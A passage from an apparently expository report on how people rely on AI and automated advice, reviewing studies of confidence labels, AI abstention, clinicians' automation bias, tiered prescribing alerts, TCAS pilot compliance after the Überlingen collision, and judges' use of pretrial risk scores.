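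Language models rarely express their confidence unless prompted, so most of their answers are plain statements. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. But the lack of a confidence phrase doesn't indicate high confidence. Without other information, the best guess is that a plain answer is about as accurate as the model's answers to similar questions usually are.

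*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a finding that hedging by an AI system reduced people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make them more accurate. If a model hedges on right and wrong answers alike, people can become more cautious without learning which answers to reject.

### Declining to advise

A system can make the advice it gives more accurate by abstaining when it is unsure. If the weld system withheld its 20 low-confidence answers, 60 of the remaining 80 would be right, so the accuracy of its advice would rise from 72% to 75%. But the inspector would have to judge the other 20 images alone. Twelve of the withheld answers were right, so an inspector who gets only 10 of those images right would have done better by following the withheld advice. This could easily happen if the images that are difficult for the AI are also difficult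 for people.

Abstention might also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two equally good options and some clearly worse ones. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

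| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| The other 340 | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and less confident participants (p = .016), although the small fall among the less confident could easily have been chance. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Before the AI first abstained, that rate was similar in the abstention group (61%) and the other group (57%). Afterwards the rates were 67% and 41%.

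Greater trust in the advice probably does not explain the 15-point difference in acceptance, because abstention did not raise the experts' stated confidence in the AI's recommendations more than other people's. Wolczynski and colleagues favour reduced mental effort as the explanation. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained rated their cognitive burden at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for other experts. However, in the researchers' analysis this reduction accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

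The design of the comparison group may explain part of this result. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised told people to switch to the other good option even when their first choice was equally good. Confident people who noticed that this advice was pointless might reasonably have ignored later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice, but the researchers could test this on only about half of the 115 experts.

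The experiment also leaves the main safety question open. The AI's advice was never wrong, so accepting it more often could only help or make no difference. With a less reliable adviser, the same change could increase over-reliance. The AI also abstained at random, so its abstentions did not indicate which decisions were difficult. The experiment therefore could not test whether people respond correctly to a system that abstains when it is unsure, by taking more care than usual.

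### Is stating the confidence enough?

Several results support displaying an AI system's confidence. Behzad and colleagues found the highest average score in the group that saw it. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people looked up facts. But a confidence label is not enough by itself, because it has to be accurate and people have to compare it with their own chance of being right.

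Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined how people's confidence in their own answers to visual puzzles affected whether they adopted an AI's answer. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw the AI's answer. In the 206 trials where the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This exploratory analysis doesn't show that the students relied on the AI appropriately. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials, so keeping their own answer was often a mistake.

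Cohen and colleagues then compared ways of presenting advice. In one experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the US law-school admission test with help from an AI that got six of them right.

| What students saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
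| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than those who saw only its answers, but they also rejected more of its right answers, so their accuracy was no better. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so this is partly a test of poor labels. The AI's own explanations helped far more, although each group had only 20 students. (The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying error.)

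In another experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and those with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, depending on what was shown with the AI's answers. Students who saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the kinds of support were not significant. The groups also received answers from different models, so the displays were not the only difference between them.

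The puzzle data suggest that people waste some of the information in a confidence display. Cohen and colleagues took the responses of the students who saw probabilities and applied a rule that accepts the AI's answer when its most likely option is far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. This estimate reuses old responses to ten puzzles, so designers would have to test the rule on new people and puzzles before adopting it.

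People may also need to see how the system performs. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced people's beliefs, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted advice. Participants in the income experiment found out after every case whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the labels. An inspector who rarely finds out which welds were cracked can't learn this from experience.

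### Reasons and separate sources

Designers can also show the reasons for a recommendation, but reasons may attract people to an adviser without making the advice better. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. The researchers used a questionnaire about each person's values to decide what the advisers would recommend and why. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. An adviser that recommended the option the person's values seemed to favour, but for reasons the person did not share, received 29%. One that matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons received 31%.

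The study recorded which adviser people would ask, and some may have chosen one because they wanted a challenge. An adviser's popularity is also a poor guide to how much authority people will give it. When participants later considered new tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time if they would only consult the adviser, and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf.

An AI system can also split its advice by data source, so that people can see whether the sources agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, which meant that people should have ignored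 agreement when judging whether the verdict was right.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagreed: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement among the verdicts like a high-confidence label. When the verdicts agreed, people followed right advice more often and rejected wrong advice less often. Disagreement made almost no difference. All the verdicts came from the same model, so even in ordinary use their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

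Overall accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points when people saw the separate verdicts, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = .074). Average accuracy was below 67% in every group and would have risen if people had just followed the AI more often, so even a clear rise would not have shown better judgement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict. People made no use of the conflicts in this experiment, so they would probably also need to know how often the AI is wrong when its sources disagree.

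## Studies of clinicians using AI advice and tiered alerts

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or crowd workers, who had little expertise for judging a system's advice. Clinicians have more, but some studies found that they followed too much wrong advice from AI systems, and others found that they ignored too much correct advice.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without questioning it. Clinical researchers often measure it by counting *negative consultations*, in which a clinician changes a correct first judgement because of wrong advice. In the weld example, these were the seven cases in which the inspector gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

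### Right judgements that wrong advice changed

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted negative consultations among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

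One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. The experts made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so the automation bias rate was 38/560, or about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

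The experts' estimates nevertheless became more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An estimate can get closer to the truth and still move to the wrong side of the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 30%, an expert who moves from 50% to 24% reduces the error from 20 points to 6 but is now below the threshold when the true figure is above it.

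The 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it measures how often this harm occurred but not how readily the experts gave in to wrong advice. If the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong in 100 of the 560 cases, the experts would have given in 38% of the time, compared with 19% if there were 200 such cases.

Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists differ a lot in their estimates of tumour cells, and one pathologist's estimate for the same image probably varies from week to week too. Nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without AI, so we can't tell how many right answers would have become wrong without it.

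There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. It may have made them worse, as the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and with only 19 widely varying cases in each group, it could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from .48 to .54 (p = .017) on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

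### Patients whose recovery contradicted the AI

Clinicians can also find out that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from such evidence, using two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. In reality, the labels made no difference to how well the drug worked. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

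| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

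In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Without it, those patients had a 20% chance of recovery instead of 70%, so six or seven more of them would have recovered with treatment.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. They accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications.

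The size of the experiment gives this defence some support. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 "highly sensitive" and 17 "less sensitive" patients. Even if the drug worked equally well in both groups, their recovery rates would differ by more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time by chance. A physician who initially believed the AI could therefore still reasonably think that the drug worked somewhat better in one group.

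The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to justify. The average physician saw about 25 untreated patients, who recovered as often as the treated ones, but still rated the useless drug as moderately effective. Some physicians may have reported the recovery rate after treatment instead of the drug's contribution to it, which would explain why both ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70. But treated patients in the other group also recovered 70% of the time, and the physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for them, so the labels still affected their judgement.

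The physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not predict how often they gave the drug or how strongly the labels influenced them.

### Surgeons and radiologists given wrong suggestions

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of an experiment by Morais and colleagues, reports that 19 surgeons judged 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Overlays on the frames suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones.

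Of the surgeons' responses, 65.4% were correct, which implies about 160 right overlays. A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been correct about 69% of the time. The surgeons had some ability to tell right overlays from wrong ones (a d′ of about 0.5), but they would have made fewer errors by accepting every overlay. Counting errors is a crude standard, because cutting in the wrong place can do far more damage than ignoring a good suggestion. The overlays were also mock-ups, and a surgeon in a real operation could move the camera or examine the tissue before cutting.

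*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made similar errors. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

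| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had some reason to expect another. A hospital could create the same expectation by demonstrating a new system on easy cases.

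Wrong advice can also be plausibly argued. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cases. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction. Leon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that surgeons tend to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. The surgeons may instead have changed some ratings because they deferred to the experts.

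AI overlays can also help surgeons. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder surgery, trainees with AI chose safer places to begin dissecting than trainees without it. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study using videos, found that overlays did not increase surgeons' false reports of injury. For one video, surgeons with overlays recognised the injury 6.7 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval was −7.4 to 20.8, so the overlays may have made no difference. Overlays could help on average even if surgeons often make errors when an overlay is wrong, as long as most overlays are right.

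### Good advice that clinicians left unused

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) found that rejecting good advice was the larger problem. It combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made diagnoses from knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. In all six, participants recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. In most of them, the researchers set the AI's accuracy at about 80%.

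Cabitza and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2 percentage points in their abstract but 3.5 in their pooled results. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer only 28% of the time. The table below shows the approximate acceptance rates implied by the published odds ratios. The middle column covers cases in which only the AI was right at first, and the last column covers cases in which only the participant was.

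| Diagnostic task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 14% | 11% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 12% |
| Heart tracings | 45% | 18% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 40% | 17% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 33% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, severity of colitis | 31% | 23% |

The participants who judged spinal X-rays accepted most of the good advice and little of the bad, and their accuracy rose by 9 points, but that study had only seven specialists and 12 images. The radiologists who judged knee scans kept nearly all their first answers, whether or not the AI was right, and their accuracy rose by 1 point.

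The pooled figures imply that, in every 100 cases, participants rejected advice that would have corrected about 12 errors and accepted advice that introduced about 2. The AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so participants with no other information should have followed it far more often. This supports the conclusion that under-reliance was the larger problem, at least if the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

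Cabitza and colleagues also report an *appropriate reliance* score of 28%, which they classify as poor. The score is low partly because, as with the appropriate influence score described earlier, agreement with the AI counts towards it only if the participant's confidence then changes in the right direction.

Clinicians could score below 50% without having responded badly to most of the advice, because the AI contradicted participants in only 27% of cases. A participant who resolved all those disagreements correctly would score only about 27%, unless their confidence also changed in the right direction in other cases. Similarly, the weld inspector from the earlier example could resolve all 38 disagreements correctly and get 94 of 100 answers right, yet score only 38% if their confidence never changed.

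Physicians may also benefit less from language models than they could. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without access to a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. It is unclear from the scores whether physicians rejected good answers or failed to ask questions that would have produced them.

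*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review, found 18 studies in which most of the doctors surveyed (64% to 86%) agreed that physicians who disagree with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. That fits the behaviour of the professionals who kept their own diagnosis in 72% of disagreements, but not that of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

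### How both patterns can occur

One likely reason the results conflict is that the studies showed the AI's advice at different points. Cabitza and colleagues used the sequential design, in which people may stick to their first answer. Vinas and colleagues showed physicians the AI's label before they had made any decision. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Asking clinicians for their own opinion first may therefore protect them from wrong advice but also make them less willing to accept correct advice.

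The tasks also gave clinicians different amounts of evidence for checking the AI's advice. A radiologist can examine a knee scan and form an independent opinion, but clinicians have no experience of an invented disease to draw on. Independent knowledge makes wrong advice easier to reject, but it can also make right advice harder to accept. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (2026), Marwaha, Choi and colleagues argue that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with their beliefs.

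Researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong about 30% of the time in the gallbladder experiment and in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and about 20% of the time in most of the studies that Cabitza and colleagues combined. When more of the advice is wrong, clinicians have more chances to over-rely on it and fewer to under-rely on it, even if they respond to it in the same way.

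Different denominators widen the gap further. The surgeons accepted 61% of the wrong overlays, but those 43 errors were about 19% of all their responses. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all responses. On that basis, the rate for the professionals in the six combined studies was about 2%, although they accepted about 18% of the wrong advice when they had been right at first. The surgeons did worse than the others on either basis, but comparing 61% with 7% greatly exaggerates the difference.

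None of these experiments tested what happens when the clinician's own skill affects the quality of the advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a study by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to estimate the AI's benefit in general, but the study shows why testing a system on prepared images may not predict how it performs in a clinic.

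It is also unclear how much clinicians' reluctance to accept advice has to do with AI, because they might give too little weight to any new evidence after making a diagnosis. To separate these explanations, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat urinary infections in written cases, before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians saw the result as an AI prediction and others as a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both groups, so any difference in how much the two groups changed their decisions would be due to the source of the result.

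### Tiered alerts in prescribing software

Clinicians also receive graded advice when they order drugs. Prescribing software can check a new order against the patient's other drugs and display an alert if the combination may be harmful. Some hospitals make all these alerts look the same, while others sort them into tiers by severity. A typical tiered system blocks the most dangerous combinations, requires a reason for less dangerous ones, and displays minor interactions for information only.

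These tiers mix two of the scales described at the start. Severity determines the tier, and the tier determines how much authority the software has over the order. Evaluators who compare compliance between tiers therefore have to separate the effect of the label from the effect of blocking the order.

*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals, only one of which tiered its alerts. Prescribers complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% and 34%, respectively.

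The software would not accept an order that triggered one of the most severe alerts until the prescriber gave up one of the two drugs, so the 100% compliance doesn't show that prescribers trusted or even read these alerts. The middle tier is a better test of whether grading changes behaviour, because prescribers could override those alerts. They complied with 29% of them, compared with 10% of similar alerts at the hospital without tiers. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so tiers may not account for the whole difference.

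Blocking an order guarantees compliance, but it stops a prescriber who has a good reason to use both drugs. It can also make staff dislike the software. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* lists obstacles to physicians' acceptance of AI, including pop-up alerts and screens that do not advance until the user deals with an alert.

### Why an override rate cannot show misuse

An *override* occurs when a prescriber continues with an order despite an alert. Hospitals can easily calculate the share of alerts that prescribers override, but many overrides are correct, so a rate of 90% may be less alarming than it looks. When an alert warns that two drugs interact, for example, the patient may have taken both safely for years, the alternative may be more dangerous, or the prescriber may already have arranged blood tests to detect any harm early.

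Suppose two hospital wards each receive 1,000 alerts, and prescribers override 900 of them on both wards:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Alerts that called for a different order | 80 | 300 |
| Of those, alerts that prescribers overrode | 0 | 200 |
| Orders that prescribers changed needlessly | 20 | 0 |

Both wards have an override rate of 90%. On Ward A, every override was correct and prescribers complied slightly too often. On Ward B, prescribers continued with 200 orders that they should have changed. If managers persuaded prescribers on Ward A to override only 80% of alerts, the extra 100 changes would all be unnecessary, and some patients would lose a drug they needed.

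Under the cost rule described earlier, the right override rate differs between tiers. Suppose harm from an interaction is 50 times as bad as a needless change to the prescription. Prescribers who have only the alert to rely on should then comply if the chance of harm is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If 20% of top-tier alerts and 1% of bottom-tier alerts would lead to harm if overridden, prescribers should comply with every top-tier alert and override every bottom-tier one. If most alerts came from the bottom tier, the override rate for all tiers combined would be high even if every response was correct.

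To find misuse, reviewers have to read the patient's record and judge whether each override was justified. They should use only the information that the prescriber had at the time, because the patient's outcome does not reliably show whether the override was sensible. Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the safest way to ensure this. If two people judge each case independently, researchers can also see how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

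Reviewers need more than the reason a prescriber selects from a menu. A prescriber in a hurry may choose "will monitor" because it is the quickest way to close the alert, so reviewers need to check whether anyone ordered the monitoring. They should also review some accepted alerts, because a review of overrides would miss the 20 needless changes on Ward A.

Reviewers rarely have time to read every record, but a simple random sample can miss the most dangerous cases. If only 10 of Ward B's 900 overrides involved top-tier alerts, a random sample of 90 would contain about one of them. It is better to review all 10 and sample the lower tiers, then report the share of unjustified overrides for each tier.

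## How rules, workload and liability shape compliance

A prescriber who overrides an alert may have to answer to an employer or a court as well as to the patient. Pilots, judges and radiologists are in a similar position. Their organisations' rules and penalties affect how they respond to each grade of advice, so an evaluator who looks only at the operator and the display can mistake the effect of a bad rule for bad judgement.

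### Two stages of collision avoidance

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airline trade association IATA and the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, describes two stages of alert. A *traffic advisory*, announced as "traffic, traffic", prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. A *resolution advisory* requires an immediate vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent, and usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

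This report classes the traffic advisory as a caution and the resolution advisory as an alarm. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by data link so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The benefit of obeying therefore depends partly on whether the other crew obeys too, which is a good reason to have one rule for everyone. IATA estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and considers the pilots' response the most important influence on how well it works.

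### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 charter flight collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The times in the table come from the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) and a summary on an aviation safety website, *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*.

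| Seconds after the traffic advisory | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both crews receive "traffic, traffic" |
| 7 | The controller instructs the Tu-154 to descend |
| 12 | The Tu-154 begins to descend |
| 14 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tu-154 and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 16 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 28 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 50 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

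The Tu-154's crew had been following the controller's instruction to descend for two seconds when TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, told them to climb. They kept descending. A compliance log would record that the other crew obeyed TCAS and the Tu-154's crew did not, but it would omit that the Tu-154's crew had conflicting instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them.

The BFU named the crew's manoeuvre as an immediate cause, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. It also found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a blog article that draws on the investigation, cites a pilot's guide that called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably have taken that to mean the controller's instructions took priority.

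Staffing also mattered, because only one controller was working. The BFU found that managers had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years. Learmount reported in Flight International that a controller at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre received an automatic alert about the two aircraft but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Swiss air traffic company later required at least two controllers at their stations at all times.

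According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its regulations in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The Swiss aviation office (BAZL) repeats the rule in *Resolution advisories* (2025). But IATA advises crews to prioritize stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings over these advisories, and not to follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft.

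### What counts as following an advisory

A clear rule makes the correct response easier to define, but an analyst still has to recognise it in flight data. Under the ICAO standard, a pilot has five seconds to start responding to a first advisory. The pilot should then accelerate vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the required rate, normally 1,500 feet per minute for a climb or descent. If TCAS later reverses or strengthens the advisory, the pilot has two and a half seconds to start responding and should accelerate at 0.35 g.

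IATA offers two ways to score the response. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after a set time, such as eight seconds, with the required rate. For a climb advisory, anything from 1,200 feet per minute up to the limit for an excessive response counts as following. Method B first works out what the pilot could have achieved by then. For a climb advisory, the calculation is:

achievable rate = rate at the start + (3 seconds × 483 feet per minute per second) − 300 feet per minute

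The three seconds are the time left after the five allowed for reacting, 483 is 0.25 g in feet per minute per second, and 300 is a margin for measurement error. The pilot must exceed the achievable rate or 1,200 feet per minute, whichever is lower.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues a "climb" advisory, and eight seconds later it is descending at 300. Method A scores this as an *opposite* response because the aircraft is still descending. Method B counts the same response as following the advisory because the achievable rate at that point is a descent of about 350 feet per minute.

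*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) applied both methods to a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The table covers the 1,029 advisories to climb, descend or level off, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| Advisory | Number | Followed, Method A | Opposite, Method A | Followed, Method B | Opposite, Method B |
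|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | under 1% |
| All | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

Under Method A, one in three responses appears dangerous, compared with one in a hundred under Method B. Most of the difference comes from level-off advisories. Even if the pilot responded correctly, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 550 after eight seconds, and Method A would count that as an opposite response. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, and Method B seems the fairer measure of what the pilot did. Method A is still useful for showing whether the aircraft had reached the required rate.

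Compliance with climb and descend advisories was low under both methods. Even under Method B, pilots followed only about a third of them. In many other cases, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too little, and in 23% of cases they did not respond measurably within eight seconds.

In the published counts, 24 of 38 climb and descend advisories (63%) produced no measurable response when the aircraft was in level flight, compared with 39 of 232 (17%) when it was already climbing or descending. Following such an advisory in level flight usually means leaving the altitude the controller assigned, so some crews may have hesitated to break that instruction, despite the rule. But 38 cases is a small sample, the radar data can't show what the crews were thinking, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons.

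TCAS typically issues level-off advisories when an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude quickly and another aircraft is at the next level. It doesn't account for the controller's clearance or the crew's intentions, so the crew may already have been planning to level off. That gives them some reason to regard the advisory as needless, although they can't be sure that the other aircraft will do what its crew intends.

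Organisations can reduce these alerts by changing the procedures that keep triggering them, which is a better remedy than urging pilots to respect the alerts. For example, IATA recommends that pilots climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute within 1,000 feet of the assigned altitude, when safe and practical.

Not following advisories appears to reduce the distance between aircraft. In close encounters with a descend advisory, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots followed it, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they moved in the opposite direction. These averages come from four, twelve and two cases, which are too few to establish how much compliance protects aircraft.

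### Training, monitoring and automatic responses

ICAO has cited EUROCONTROL's finding as 40 to 50% of advisories "wrongly flown", which matches Method B. This figure includes pilots who responded weakly or too strongly, so it doesn't mean that pilots disregarded nearly half of the advisories. The measured rate can vary widely with the definition of compliance. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

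The training programme was effective, whereas changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Gaps in training may well be part of the problem in ordinary operations. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots had trained for the rarer advisories, in which one aircraft must cross the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory, about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. That figure would be more informative alongside the rate for pilots who followed their advisories.

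Airlines can also monitor compliance without punishing crews. IATA recommends that analysts review every resolution advisory in the aircraft's recorded data and check whether the crew reported it. A safety manager can review an animation of the flight with crews who reported the advisory. If a crew didn't report it, typically only a designated *gatekeeper* may contact them, which can protect their identity. IATA wants the debriefing to be a positive opportunity to learn. A pilot who expected punishment would have a reason to hide the event, and the airline would lose the pilot's explanation, which radar can't provide.

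On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre, and ICAO recommends that Airbus operators use this mode as much as possible. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance for crossing climbs. An evaluator therefore has to test each type of advisory separately, and also has to record whether pilots disengage the autopilot when its response is correct.

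### How judges depart from risk scores

Judges have much more freedom than pilots to disregard advice. In the United States, a judge often decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or to require *cash bail*, money that the person must deposit to be released. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help with this decision. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe how it produces a recommendation:

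1. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history.
2. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent one.
3. A local formula combines these scores with the jurisdiction's circumstances and values to recommend release, bail or monitoring conditions.

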